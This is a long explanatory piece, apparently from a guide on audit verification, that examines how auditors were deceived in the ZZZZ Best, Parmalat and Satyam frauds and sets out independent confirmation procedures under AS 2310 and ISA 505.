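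Before the visit, Gray had signed a confidentiality letter. He promised to be the firm's only representative on the tour and to keep the building's location from everyone else, including his own colleagues. He also promised not to make follow-up calls to any contractor or insurer, the building's owner, or anyone else involved in the project. The ban on calls ruled out almost everyone who could have told him that the job was fake. It did little for confidentiality, which a real customer might have good reasons to want, because Gray could have phoned the owner and still kept the address to himself.

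Gray could have looked up the building permit without calling anyone on the list. When Congressman Norman Lent asked whether he had checked it, Gray said that this hadn't been necessary, since he had seen the client's own paperwork. A law firm was also already working on the seventeenth floor, and its staff would surely have noticed a flood, but the visit was on a Sunday, when they were not there to ask.

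Gray needed several separate things to be true, and walking through a real building could establish only one of them:

| Claim | What the tour offered | Who else would have known |
|---|---|---|
| The building exists | Gray stood in it | Anyone passing by |
| Water damaged it | Morze's and Roddy's word | The owner, the law firm on floor 17 |
| Someone repaired the damage | New carpet and paint, as in any newly finished building | The construction supervisor, the city's permit office |
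| ZZZZ Best did the repairs | Signs on the walls and Morze's word | The construction supervisor, the owner |
| An insurer was paying | Roddy's word | The insurer, the owner |

A visitor to a staged site can still expose a fraud by measuring something. In February 1987 Gray signed another confidentiality letter and toured the building for the San Diego contract. According to The Hustle's *The secretary who helped uncover one of America’s strangest Ponzi schemes*, ZZZZ Best had leased it and filled it with cleaning equipment. Gray later testified that each of the building's eight storeys was about 15,000 square feet, which makes about 120,000 in all. The contract covered 782,000 square feet of carpet, about six and a half times as much. Labaton points out that the largest office building in San Diego had only 525,000 square feet.

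Labaton calls this hard evidence of a massive fraud. He was arguing for his clients, but the sum is easy to check and he seems to be right. The firm did nothing, and the share price doubled over the next two months.

### How it ended

The first direct warning came from Norman Rothberg, who did part-time accounting for Interstate and had overheard people talking about fake restoration jobs. In April 1987 he asked Ernst & Whinney for $25,000 in return for proof, and the firm refused. ZZZZ Best officials then paid him more than $17,000 to keep quiet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accountant for ZZZZ Best Convicted of Fraud*. When the auditors asked Minkow about Rothberg, Minkow said he didn't know him.

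The next damage to the company came from false card charges, not from its restoration business. In January 1986 Robin Swanson, a secretary, ordered $23.95 worth of flowers from a shop that Minkow had bought for an associate, and the shop charged her card $601.11. She sued in small claims court and won. That autumn she sent her documents to Daniel Akst, a reporter at the *Los Angeles Times*, who came across them again the following spring while clearing out his desk to change jobs. His article of 22 May 1987 described $72,000 of false card charges at ZZZZ Best itself. The company's shares fell by about a quarter that day.

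A week later, Ernst & Whinney's auditors found cancelled cheques that Minkow had personally written to Rothberg, the man he claimed not to know. The investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert resigned on 1 June and the auditors on 2 June. Their resignations ended a $25 million deal to buy KeyServ, a much larger carpet-cleaning business that served Sears customers. Morze later said the purchase would have brought in enough real business for them to drop the restoration jobs, and that it was about four days from closing when the article came out.

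People in the restoration trade could have raised the alarm much earlier. In May, ZZZZ Best announced a $13.8 million contract in Dallas. Kurt Blackmon, who ran a major restoration firm in nearby Fort Worth, told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be the largest contract ever and that he had never heard of it. His own firm had charged $2.1 million to clean up after the fire at the Las Vegas Hilton. The paper printed his doubts in July, after the auditors had left. But the San Diego contract, signed the previous December, was already worth nearly four times the Hilton job, and a call to almost anyone in the trade would probably have revealed how odd that was.

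Minkow resigned on 2 July and ZZZZ Best filed for bankruptcy on 8 July, a little over two years after the fake restoration work began. Swanson is a better candidate than Rothberg for the source who exposed the fraud, because she had her own card records and kept pursuing the matter. Rothberg's lawyer argued that his client's allegations had caused the company's collapse. Rothberg did have more relevant information, and Swanson's documents contained nothing about fake buildings. But he worked for an accomplice's company and took Minkow's money to keep quiet. The auditors might have found the cheques without Swanson, but they had known of Rothberg's allegation since April and had not resigned over it.

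### Six weeks of silence

When Ernst & Whinney resigned, it gave its reasons only to ZZZZ Best's managers and directors. The company took the full 15 days allowed to report the change of auditor to the SEC, and Ernst & Whinney then took the full 30 days allowed to comment on that report. The company's notice did not mention the fraud allegation, although Ernst & Whinney had insisted that it should. Gray met the replacement auditors, Price Waterhouse, on 4 June and, according to his own memo, expressed no reservations about the managers' integrity, pending an investigation by the board. Ernst & Whinney did forward an anonymous letter alleging fraud to the SEC on 17 June. Its own letter, which said that a major restoration contract might not exist, became public only after the bankruptcy.

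The delay cost lenders money. The Los Angeles Times' profile *Barry Minkow* reports that in June Minkow borrowed $1 million from a board member and $2 million from Prudential-Bache, which took his ZZZZ Best shares as security. Neither lender got the money back, according to *Auditing Cases*.

Ernst & Whinney said that it had done everything required and more. The Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best's Accountants Cited for Laxity* (1988) makes it fairly clear that the rules allowed the firm to wait. An auditor also takes a real risk by publicly accusing a client on the word of a man who wants $25,000. But by 29 May the firm had the cheques. It could have truthfully told the SEC at once that it was unable to establish whether the contracts existed, without accusing anyone. The SEC later shortened both deadlines.

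At the hearings, members of Congress asked why the Los Angeles police had so quickly worked out a fraud that the auditors had missed. An Ernst & Whinney partner replied that the police "were tipped off" (as Flesher records), but Rothberg had tipped off Ernst & Whinney too.

### Making a visit that is hard to stage

The checker should start with a list of every job, including street addresses. If the company won't supply addresses, nobody can test whether the jobs exist, and the checker should report that rather than accept a guided tour. The checker should choose sites from the list at random and visit on a working day, when tenants and builders will be there. Because 90% of ZZZZ Best's jobs were invented, one random choice would have had a 90% chance of picking an invented job, and two choices a 99% chance of picking at least one. If a site needs notice for safety reasons, the checker can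 give notice for several sites and pick one on the morning of the visit. The checker should also bring the contract and compare its quantities with the building.

The next step is to find out who owns and runs each counterparty, including suppliers. Company registers and credit reports are a good start, but a name may not be enough. A search on Interstate would have turned up Padgett, but no register would have shown that he and Minkow were friends from the gym. An auditor should also ask whether the counterparty could really do the business shown in the records, and the same question applies to Wirecard's partner companies. A firm with a $50 credit rating is unlikely to be the source of $8 million. The auditor should then ask who is ultimately paying, and contact that insurer through a number the company didn't provide.

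Finally, an auditor should talk to someone who would know if the work were invented and has no reason to protect the company. The person at the door may not qualify, since Minkow's men had paid the security officer. The building's owner, a tenant or the construction supervisor would have been a better choice. The auditor should ask what has happened to the building over the past year and wait to see whether they mention the flood. A competitor can help even without the address, as Blackmon did from the price alone.

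An inspector who has signed a letter like Gray's can't do any of this. An inspector can reasonably agree to keep what they learn secret, but not to stop asking questions. If the company insists on choosing who the inspector may talk to, the inspector should record the job as unverified, even if the building looks convincing.

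## Sending the confirmation request yourself (Parmalat)

Unlike ZZZZ Best, which had to invent its main customer, Parmalat used the name of a real bank. The bank would have told any auditor who asked that the account did not exist. The auditors only had to send the bank a question and receive its answer without either passing through Parmalat. They didn't have to find out who owned the bank.

Calisto Tanzi founded Parmalat near Parma, in northern Italy, in 1961 and built it on milk that keeps for months without refrigeration. By the late 1980s the company was in financial trouble, partly because it had put €130 million into a television station that collapsed. Time (2004), drawing on executives' testimony to Italian magistrates, reports that accurate accounts would have shown a loss every year from 1990. Parmalat instead reported profits, kept borrowing and bought other companies. Vito Zincani,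 the chief investigating magistrate in Parma, said it "had to grow to hide the debt".

### Why Bonlat needed a bank account

Parmalat's simplest trick was to bill supermarkets twice for the same delivery and borrow against both invoices. An executive who helped run this scheme said that as many as 300 people at the company knew about it. But Parmalat still had to hide large losses, especially in Latin America, and the money the Tanzi family was taking out. It moved these to offshore shell companies. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*, the fullest account, cites testimony that the shells held €1.5 billion of non-existent assets by 1998. The next year Parmalat replaced them with a single company in the Cayman Islands, Bonlat Financing Corporation.

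This is a simplified example of what Bonlat did. Suppose a dairy in Brazil loses €100 million. Parmalat "sells" Bonlat a worthless trademark for €100 million, so Parmalat's own books show a claim on Bonlat that makes up for the loss. But Parmalat owns Bonlat, so when accountants combine the two sets of books, the claim cancels against Bonlat's debt and the loss reappears. Bonlat therefore needs €100 million of assets from outside the group to keep the loss hidden.

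One way to get them was to invent a sale. In 1999 Bonlat recorded the sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million, or about 27 kilograms of powder for every person in Cuba. The milk supposedly came from a Singapore company that listed Parmalat's switchboard operator as its chief executive without telling him.

Customers are supposed to pay, though, and an old unpaid bill attracts questions. Cash can stay in a bank for years without anyone expecting it to move. So Bonlat needed an account to hold the proceeds of its invented deals. Fausto Tonna, the chief financial officer, said he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random.

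At the end of each quarter, executives estimated how much debt Bonlat had built up, looked at the results the group wanted to report, and made documents to fit. According to SEC figures cited by Storelli, Bonlat's worthless assets grew from $2 billion at the end of 2001 to $7 billion a year later.

### The letter of 6 March 2003

By the end of 2002 the account supposedly contained €3.95 billion in cash and securities. That was about 38% of Parmalat's assets, according to ICMR's *Parmalat How the Milk Spilled*, and nearly all the cash the group claimed to have.

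The evidence for it was a letter dated 6 March 2003 that appeared to come from Bank of America. The forgers seem to have copied the bank's logo with a scanner, according to Italian press reports cited in Just Food's *Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy*. Grant Thornton's Italian firm obtained the letter while auditing Bonlat, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. The complaint summarised in the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A* alleges that the firm relied on this false confirmation when it certified Bonlat's 2002 accounts.

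It is much less clear how Grant Thornton sent its request, or whether it sent one at all. According to ICMR, the firm said that Bonlat had shown it the letter. If so, the confirmation came through the client, as some did at Satyam. If Grant Thornton did write to the bank, somebody must have diverted the request or swapped the reply, because the account didn't exist. Parmalat's staff could have diverted the request if they posted the auditors' mail, or swapped the reply if it came to their offices. Parmalat executives also testified that the Grant Thornton partners in charge knew about the fraud and helped with it, which the partners denied. If the executives were right, nobody needed to intercept the request or the reply.

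In all of these versions, the people who wanted the false answer controlled how it reached the audit file. This means $q$ in the earlier formula was close to 1, so the letter was little better as evidence than Parmalat's own ledger.

Bonlat's 2002 accounts fed into the group's accounts for that year, and the same assets appeared in the group's half-year accounts for June 2003. Parmalat gave those figures to US investors when it tried to sell them $100 million of notes that autumn, and told them that "liquidity is high". It also falsely said it had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its own bonds. The claim looked plausible because the company appeared to have almost €4 billion in the bank.

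Parmalat's reported cash looked odd even to someone who couldn't verify it. In The CFO's *Parmalat*, Philip Middleton of Ernst & Young points out that the deposits supposedly earned €75 million a year while Parmalat paid €400 million in interest on its debt. On €3.95 billion, that is a return of about 1.9%, while a bond that Parmalat issued in April 2002 paid 6%. At those rates, keeping the cash instead of repaying debt would have cost about €160 million a year. This was a good reason to call the bank, though it didn't prove fraud, since a company might hold cash for acquisitions.

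In June 2003, when Parmalat's books showed nearly €4 billion at Bank of America, the bank's chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, flew to Parma to see Tanzi. The bank later described the visit as a courtesy call with no substantive discussion of Parmalat's finances.

### How two firms divided the audit

Italian law required companies to change their auditor every nine years, so in 1999 Grant Thornton had to hand the group audit to Deloitte. But Parmalat kept Grant Thornton on for many subsidiaries, including the newly created Bonlat. Grant Thornton audited as much as 49% of the group's assets, according to The CFO. Some executives testified that they had set up Bonlat to keep the false transactions away from Deloitte.

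The usual argument for rotating auditors is that a new one has no old opinions to defend. Parmalat avoided this fresh scrutiny by having its old auditor, Grant Thornton, continue to audit the false assets. Deloitte, the new auditor, relied heavily on Grant Thornton's work when it signed the group accounts, and auditing sources told The CFO that Deloitte did no checks of its own on the Bank of America account.

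Auditors in three of Deloitte's foreign offices raised concerns about Parmalat. On 28 March 2003, three weeks after the date on the forged letter, the Maltese office questioned a $7 billion transfer between group companies, which also turned out to be fictitious. Deloitte's auditor in Brazil objected so strongly to Parmalat's accounts there that the matter reached Deloitte's chief executive in New York, and the auditor later stopped working on Parmalat. In Argentina, a partner asked so many questions that Tonna called them "offensive and ridiculous" and ended Deloitte's work for Parmalat in that country.

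Deloitte says it behaved properly, and fairly points out that the investigation began only after it raised concerns in October 2003. But it had been group auditor for four years, and a single letter to Bank of America would have tested more than a third of the group's assets.

### From Epicurum to the bank's denial

Deloitte's concerns were about a different invention, a Cayman Islands investment fund called Epicurum. Tonna and his colleagues had created it in 2002 to take over some of Bonlat's false assets, because they had decided that Bonlat was getting too big. Parmalat claimed to have about €500 million in the fund. On 31 October 2003 Deloitte said it could not certify Parmalat's accounts because it lacked information about this investment. Consob, the Italian stock market regulator, then made Parmalat disclose more, and the shares fell by 8%.

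On 12 November Parmalat promised to withdraw its money from Epicurum, but on 8 December it admitted that it had failed to. Around the same time it repaid a €150 million bond four days late, even though it reported having €4.2 billion in cash.

On 9 December the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Parmalat's debt to junk. The same day, according to the SEC, Tanzi and his son met a New York investment firm to discuss a buyout. When someone from the firm mentioned the large cash balance, the son said the cash was not there. The finance chief then joined them and said the company had never bought back the €2.9 billion of bonds and actually owed €10 billion. The next day the firm told Parmalat that the company would have to make this public. Parmalat was unwilling, and the firm dropped the buyout. Tanzi resigned a few days later, and Enrico Bondi, a turnaround specialist, took over.

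Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton now wrote to Bank of America. The bank replied that it had no such account for Bonlat and that the letter of 6 March was false. Parmalat announced this on 19 December. The Taipei Times reported that the company's shares fell 66% that day. Parmalat went into administration on 24 December.

Sources disagree about when the bank first knew. The CFO says it told Grant Thornton "as early as last November", without giving a source. If so, Grant Thornton would have withheld the news for weeks, but the firm said it had informed Consob and prosecutors immediately. Storelli dates the bank's fax to 9 December and cites the SEC among others, but the SEC gives that date for the New York meeting, so he may have confused the two.

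The other two dates are compatible. A judicial source told Reuters that the bank's representative in Italy had an employee call the New York office on 12 December, and that the office replied the same day that the account did not exist (NBC News Clone's *Bank of America aware of Parmalat's woes*). The source said investigators had emails and a staff member's testimony to support this. According to Parmalat's statement, the bank told Grant Thornton on 17 December. The bank's Italian office therefore most likely found out on the 12th and the auditor on the 17th. Parmalat's shares and bonds kept trading between those dates, and prosecutors wanted to know why the representative had said nothing.

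The date of Grant Thornton's new query isn't known, so we can't say exactly how long the auditor waited for a reply. But the call on 12 December shows that the right office could answer within a day.

The forged letter went undetected for just over nine months, from its date to the bank's reply on 17 December. Estimates of when the false accounting began range from the late 1980s to 1995, so the fraud had run for eight to fifteen years when it collapsed. The forgers must have satisfied auditors in other ways for most of that time.

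### The debts that were missing

Asking about the account would have exposed the fraud, but not how much Parmalat owed. In January 2004 PricewaterhouseCoopers, the new auditor, put the group's net debt (borrowing minus cash) at €14.3 billion. Parmalat had declared €1.82 billion for September 2003. The fake account explains about €4 billion of the €12.5 billion difference, and the false bond buybacks another €2.9 billion. That leaves very roughly €5.6 billion of other debt missing from the balance sheet. Kaplan, the US judge who handled much of the litigation, cites a similar total in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation*, nearly $10 billion of understated debt.

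These are failures of completeness. When Parmalat recorded that it had bought back a bond, the debt disappeared from its balance sheet, and an auditor who confirmed every debt still listed would have found nothing wrong. Parmalat also relabelled some bank loans as loans between its own companies, which cancel out when accountants combine the group's books. The SEC alleged that Parmalat did this with €300 million of debt, while investors who sued put the figure at $4.49 billion. To find such debts, an auditor has to start with the bondholders and lenders, or with the interest payments.

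Alberto Ferraris, who replaced Tonna as chief financial officer in March 2003, could not see why Parmalat was paying so much interest on the €5.4 billion of debt in its books. His colleagues would not give him full access to the accounts, so he had two people he trusted call Parmalat's operations around the world. They estimated the debt at €14 billion, very close to what PricewaterhouseCoopers later found with access to the company's files. Ferraris took the figure to Tanzi in mid-October. By his account, Tanzi shrugged and said that eight, eleven or fourteen billion was "all the same". Ferraris resigned but did not make the figure public.

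### Who was deceived

The banks and the auditors said Parmalat had tricked them. The head of Grant Thornton's Italian firm said in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times, "If anything, it was we who were victims of grave fraud." Grant Thornton International expelled the Italian firm from its network in January 2004.

Bank of America wrote off $425 million. But it had earned more than $30 million since 1997 from arranging Parmalat's financing, and one of its former managers in Milan confessed to taking more than €20 million in commissions from Parmalat. The bank said it had not known about the commissions. It may well have been both a victim of the letter and careless about its client.

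The US courts never gave a clear answer. In 2005 Kaplan let investors' fraud claims go ahead against the international bodies of both audit firms, on the basis that the Italian auditors were their agents, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The investors' class actions later settled. Bondi, who ran Parmalat after the collapse, sued Bank of America for $10 billion, and the bank countersued, accusing Parmalat of fraud and of trying to shift the blame. JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement* (2009) reports that they settled in 2009 for $100 million, only part of it in cash.

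Later that year Kaplan dismissed three other suits against the bank and Grant Thornton. Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed* reports his reasoning that Parmalat could not recover money for a fraud by its own executives, who had raised the funds for the company even if some of them meant to steal part of it. An appeals court upheld a judgment for the bank in 2011, though it also held that a related case belonged in a state court (Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds District Court Must Mandatorily Abstain*). The reasoning in the 2009 dismissals concerned whether Parmalat could sue, so it would apply equally whether Grant Thornton had been fooled or had helped.

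### The procedure, and the rules behind it

In the United States, the relevant rule is AS 2310, which the PCAOB (2023) rewrote because the old version was more than thirty years old. The new version covers fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The international equivalent is ISA 505, which the IAASB is still revising. The board discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and was due to review a version for public comment in December, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). If the board approves that version, public consultation will open in February 2027. The IAASB aims for a final standard in the first quarter of 2028.

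Neither standard applied in its present form when Bonlat was audited, but both help show what a checker should do and where the letter would have failed.

1. **Select the balance.** Start with the largest ones. AS 2310 now requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, or else to get reliable evidence by looking directly at an outside source's records. US auditors have had to confirm customers' debts since 1939, but the requirement for cash is new. It would have made the Bonlat account impossible to skip. ISA 505 sets out how to confirm a balance but doesn't say that cash must be confirmed, and members of Australia's standards board were still asking whether it should in June 2026, as the minutes of the AUASB (2026) record.

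2. **Find the address independently.** The auditor should look up the bank's address and phone number without the client's help. ISA 505 requires properly addressed requests, and the guidance in the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* includes testing whether addresses are valid. Bank of America was easy to find, so this step would have changed little at Parmalat. At Equity Funding it would have exposed the rented office in Chicago.

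3. **Send the request.** Under both standards this is the auditor's job, so the client's post room should never see the envelope. The client may still have to sign an authorisation, since many banks won't answer without one. It is better to leave the amount blank. A busy clerk might sign a form that already says €3.95 billion, but would have to look up the account to fill in a figure. The same letter can ask about the company's other accounts and loans at that bank.

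4. **Receive the reply.** AS 2310 makes the auditor responsible for receiving it, and ISA 505, in the matching text from the AUASB, requires return details that bring it straight to the auditor. If Bonlat did hand over the letter, this is the rule that would have disqualified it as a confirmation.

5. **Authenticate it.** The FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), a draft by the UK's audit regulator that reproduces much of the international text, treats a reply that arrives indirectly as a reason for doubt. The auditor must then get more evidence, and can phone the supposed sender to ask whether it wrote the reply. For the letter of 6 March, one call to the bank's New York office would probably have been enough.

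6. **Follow up.** If the bank doesn't answer, the auditor should check the address and ask again, and then try another route. The British draft suggests going to the bank in person. If managers refuse to let the auditor write, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why and to consider whether they are hiding fraud. An unreasonable refusal can affect the audit opinion.

The old US standard already included the most important of these rules, that auditors keep control of requests and replies, along with a warning that a faxed answer might need further checking. The PCAOB says that its inspectors have continued to find problems with confirmations and that some auditors have faced enforcement action over failures such as losing control of the process. A stricter rule on cash would have forced the auditors to ask about Bonlat's account, but it would not have guaranteed that they posted the letter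 themselves.

The procedure also fails if the auditor is part of the fraud, as Parmalat's executives said Grant Thornton's partners were. For a balance this large, the group auditor should send its own request rather than rely on the subsidiary's auditor to send one. Deloitte would then have heard from the bank even if Grant Thornton had never asked.

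## Tracing each document to its source (Satyam)

Parmalat's auditors relied on one forged bank letter, while Satyam's auditors, Price Waterhouse, had forged papers in the names of six banks. For some quarters, they also had genuine letters that five of those banks had sent directly to their office. They compared the papers with one another for more than eight years, but Satyam had supplied nearly all of them.

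The fullest account of the audit is SEBI's *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*, the order that G. Mahalingam, a member of the regulator's board, signed in January 2018. SEBI both brought the case and decided it, and an appeal tribunal later overturned much of the decision. But Price Waterhouse did not dispute that the bank documents it relied on were forged, and the order sets out the firm's replies at length.

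### What Raju admitted

In an email of 7 January 2009, Ramalinga Raju admitted that ₹5,040 crore (50.4 billion rupees) of the ₹5,361 crore in cash on Satyam's books, or 94%, was invented. He also admitted to ₹490 crore of invented debts from customers, ₹376 crore of invented interest and a hidden liability of ₹1,230 crore. Together, these four items left a hole of ₹7,136 crore in the balance sheet, which he attributed entirely to profits that the company had inflated over several years. Investigators traced the false bank balances back to 2001 and the false invoices to 2003.

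### Six banks

Satyam had more than 125 bank accounts around the world, but it kept the invented money in very few of them. These are the balances for 30 September 2008, in crores of rupees:

| Bank | Satyam's books | The bank's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Baroda, New York (current account) | 1,782.60 | 50.72 |
| HSBC (fixed deposits) | 798.95 | nil |
| ICICI Bank (fixed deposits) | 725.30 | nil |
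| HDFC Bank (fixed deposits) | 704.16 | nil |
| Citibank (fixed deposits) | 613.32 | 1.32 |
| BNP Paribas (fixed deposits) | 476.64 | 8.64 |
| Total | 5,100.97 | 60.68 |

The audited figures showed ₹5,312.62 crore of cash and bank balances, slightly less than the total in Raju's email. The share held at these six banks was therefore

$$\frac{1{,}782.60 + 3{,}318.37}{5{,}312.62} \approx 0.96.$$

Direct replies from six banks would have tested 96% of the cash and exposed all of the invented part. The shortfall at those banks comes to ₹5,040.29 crore, which is the figure Raju himself gave. Bank balances made up about 70% of Satyam's total assets, so the six replies would also have tested most of the balance sheet.

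An answer from Bank of Baroda alone would have been enough to expose the fraud. In June 2007 the books already overstated Satyam's balance there by ₹494 crore. SEBI got the true balances for six quarter-ends, and none was above ₹51 crore.

Bank of Baroda told SEBI that it had never received a request from Price Waterhouse. One of the firm's managers testified that the firm had written to the bank in the early years, got no reply, and then switched to a form that American bankers accept. The firm could not produce a copy of any such letter. Its files held confirmations for only 12 of the 34 quarters it had audited. According to SEBI, all 12 were photocopies of emails that had come through Satyam, whose employee in New Jersey dealt with the bank. Price Waterhouse did write directly to banks where Satyam had little or no money.

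### Where the auditors' papers came from

To test the New York account, the auditors compared the balance in Satyam's ledger with a bank reconciliation, which explains any differences between a company's ledger and its bank statement, such as cheques that have not yet cleared. They then compared the reconciliation with the monthly bank statement. Mahalingam found that all these documents had come from Satyam. Its staff wrote the ledger and the reconciliation, and the forged monthly statements arrived from the chairman's office by internal courier.

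The auditors checked Satyam's fixed-term deposits mainly by inspecting the receipts that banks issue for such deposits. They matched each receipt to Satyam's list of deposits and traced the money to the monthly bank statements. The forgeries supported one another because a forged bank statement could show money leaving for a deposit that didn't exist.

The whole record set looked like this:

| Record | What it supported | How the auditors got it |
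|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Cash, sales and customers' debts | From Satyam's accounts staff |
| Bank reconciliation | The match between ledger and bank | From Satyam's accounts staff |
| Monthly bank statements | The New York account, and payments from customers | From the chairman's office, through Satyam officials |
| Fixed deposit receipts | Deposits at five banks | From the chairman's office, through Satyam officials |
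| Bank confirmation letters | Both kinds of balance | Mostly through Satyam |
| Sales invoices | Revenue and customers' debts | From Satyam's invoicing system |

### Invoices with no work behind them

Satyam needed sales to explain where the cash had come from. A real sale left records in six linked computer systems. Staff gave the job a project number, recorded its details, assigned people to it and logged their hours. A billing system turned the hours into a draft bill, and an invoicing system turned that into an invoice. Staff then transferred the invoice to the ledger.

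For urgent bills, someone with an administrator's login could also load data from an Excel spreadsheet straight into the invoicing system. The forgers used this shortcut to create 7,561 invoices worth ₹5,118 crore. Another 27 invoices, worth $58 million, billed seven nonexistent customers for software products, which Satyam hardly sold.

Inspecting the invoices more closely would not have exposed the false ones. When Price Waterhouse's lawyers showed several to Satyam's head of business finance during cross-examination, he could not tell which were false. But according to SEBI, none of the 7,561 false invoices had a corresponding project or billing entry, so an auditor who traced one to the billing system would have found no record of it.

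Some of these invoices turned up in the auditors' samples. Srinivas Talluri, the partner who signed the accounts from April 2007, offered this as evidence of his innocence, arguing that an auditor who knew about the fraud would have kept them out. This is weak evidence, since a complicit auditor could have passed them. But the invoices' presence in the samples does show that sampling was not the problem. The audit team compared them with timesheets, work orders and bank statements, but those had also come from Satyam.

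Price Waterhouse said that 74,625 invoices had entered the system through the spreadsheet shortcut, so about one in ten of those was false. A random sample of 29 of them would have had a 95% chance of including at least one false invoice. The firm said it had not known about the shortcut. Mahalingam replied that auditors have a duty to learn how a client's invoicing works. In December 2005 Satyam had also emailed the audit team an administrator's login for a test copy of the billing system. Nobody could establish whether the auditors used it, because most of the access logs no longer existed when the investigation began.

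### The records that disagreed

Four other kinds of record did not fit, or seemed not to fit, the false accounts. An auditor could only have used the ones within reach, so it matters who held each of them:

| Record | Who held it | Did the auditors have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily statements for the New York account | Satyam's accounts department | Not proved |
| Letters sent directly by the five deposit banks | Price Waterhouse | Yes, for some quarters |
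| Tax certificates and tax returns | Satyam | Yes, according to an audit manager, as copies from Satyam |
| Invoicing system compared with the ledger | Satyam, whose internal auditors reported mismatches | They said they had checked reconciliations, but there was no proof they had seen the reports |

Satyam's staff printed and filed the daily statements, which arrived by email and showed the true balance. SEBI alleged that staff made entries from them during the month, then reversed some to match the forged monthly statement, and that the auditors knew. Price Waterhouse denied ever hearing of the daily statements and said the papers SEBI produced had no letterhead and covered whole months. Mahalingam accepted that the evidence did not prove the auditors had known about the daily statements or the reversals.

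The direct letters are much more damaging because they were in the auditors' own files. Price Waterhouse received 13 letters from the five deposit banks between June 2007 and September 2008, including at least one from each bank. One letter per bank each quarter would have made 30. SEBI alleged that the 13 letters showed the true balances.

The tax records are the weakest of the four. In India a bank deducts tax from the interest it pays and gives the customer a certificate, which the customer uses to claim credit. A bank can't deduct tax from interest it never paid, so invented deposits should leave interest in the books with no matching certificate. SEBI charged that the tax figures in Satyam's books, balance sheet and tax return did not match, and that the auditors had failed to check the certificates. Price Waterhouse answered that the figures covered different things, including tax on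 rent and fees and corrections from earlier years. Mahalingam dropped the charge because SEBI had not shown how the mismatch related to the fraud. A fairer test would have been to compare the interest in the ledger with the certificates for the five banks alone, if the certificates were obtained from the banks or the tax office.

Until the end of 2007, comparing the invoicing system with the ledger could have revealed some of the false invoices. By SEBI's count, 958 of the 7,561 false invoices never reached the ledger, and 935 of those date from the seven quarters between April 2006 and December 2007. From January 2008, every false invoice appeared in both systems, so a comparison would have revealed none of them. Satyam's internal auditors noticed mismatches for three customers (Agilent, Citigroup and Bear Stearns) in early 2007, though it is unclear whether false invoices caused them. Price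 Waterhouse said there was no evidence that it had received the internal auditors' reports. It also said that it had checked reconciliations of the two systems from time to time, and Mahalingam asked how it had then missed the problem.

### The ₹1,425 crore that nobody recorded

Satyam also left real money out of its ledger. In 2007 and 2008 it received ₹1,425 crore in its bank accounts through cheques drawn on behalf of various companies, and it spent the money. It later paid out ₹195 crore. The difference, ₹1,230 crore, equals the hidden liability in Raju's email. This suggests that the two are the same borrowing, although Price Waterhouse dated the outgoing payments to October and November 2008, just after the date of the balance sheet Raju described.

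This was a failure of completeness: the ledger omitted the loans, so no test that began with a ledger entry could have found them. A letter asking the banks only for the balance would also have missed them, because Satyam had already used the money. An auditor would have had to get full statements from the banks and look for each large receipt in the ledger.

Price Waterhouse said that Satyam had kept no documents for the receipts and had not mentioned the borrowing in its board minutes. Mahalingam dropped this charge too, because SEBI had not explained how the auditors could have found the money. That seems generous to the firm, since genuine bank statements for those accounts would have listed the cheques, and he had already criticised the auditors for taking the statements from Satyam.

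### What Price Waterhouse replied

The firm's most important reply was that the two sets of bank letters covered different accounts at different branches, so it had added the balances together. For BNP Paribas in September 2008, the letter sent directly by the bank showed ₹8.64 crore and the letter that came through Satyam showed ₹468 crore. The total, ₹476.64 crore, matched the figure in the books.

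This arithmetic supports the firm. SEBI had alleged that the auditors ignored the direct letters and relied only on the forged ones, which supposedly matched the books. At BNP Paribas, the forged letter alone did not match the books, and the auditors needed the true letter to reach the total. They probably did believe the two letters showed parts of one balance.

But the auditors had little reason to believe it. SEBI points out that no bank had ever written to them directly from more than one branch, and that nothing in the letters indicated the figures were partial. The forged letters gave a single total for each bank, although Satyam claimed to have more than 20 deposits at each and the auditors had asked for details. One letter from ICICI Bank did not name Satyam. The auditors could have settled the matter by phoning BNP Paribas about the ₹468 crore.

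The firm also said the receipts and letters had looked real. The letters were signed and on what appeared to be the banks' own letterhead, and the professional guidance recommended inspecting deposit receipts. Talluri submitted a handwriting expert's report to show that the Bank of Baroda confirmations matched ones SEBI had got from the bank. Mahalingam thought this missed the point, since the auditors should have asked the bank whatever the papers looked like. But he accepted that banks had no standard format for their replies, and that there was no proof the auditors could have checked the balances online.

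Finally, Price Waterhouse said that banks often failed to answer auditors. It cited circulars that India's central bank sent to banks about the problem in 2011, and a review which found that audit firms were still not strictly following the confirmation standard in 2013. For September 2006 and September 2007, the firm also asked 38 customers to confirm what they owed. One replied, and the firm stopped asking in 2008.

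This difficulty was real, but it excuses little here. HSBC and BNP Paribas each wrote directly to the auditors in five of the six quarters, so for those two banks the problem was how the auditors used the replies. For the other banks, SEBI found no record that the firm had followed up any of its requests. A member of the audit team said they had asked Satyam why some letters were missing, then relied on the receipts and on letters from the company.

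Price Waterhouse also admitted that it had let Satyam send the requests for the deposit balances. An audit manager signed each request, and Satyam sent it to the bank with a covering letter. The firm's manual warned that a client who handled confirmations might withhold or alter them. Even so, some banks sent true answers straight to the auditors. The fraud went undetected because the auditors assumed that a forged letter supplied what a bank's reply had left out.

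### Negligence or collusion

According to the Securities Appellate Tribunal's *Appeal No. 6 of 2018* (2019), the Bombay High Court had ruled in 2010 that SEBI could not issue orders against auditors who had merely left something out, without intent or connivance. Mahalingam had no direct proof of collusion, but inferred it from how many lapses there were and how long they had lasted. He barred the Price Waterhouse network from auditing listed companies in India for two years, and barred Talluri and his predecessor, S. Gopalakrishnan, for three. He also ordered the two men and the firm's Bangalore partnership to give up ₹13.09 crore of fees, plus interest.

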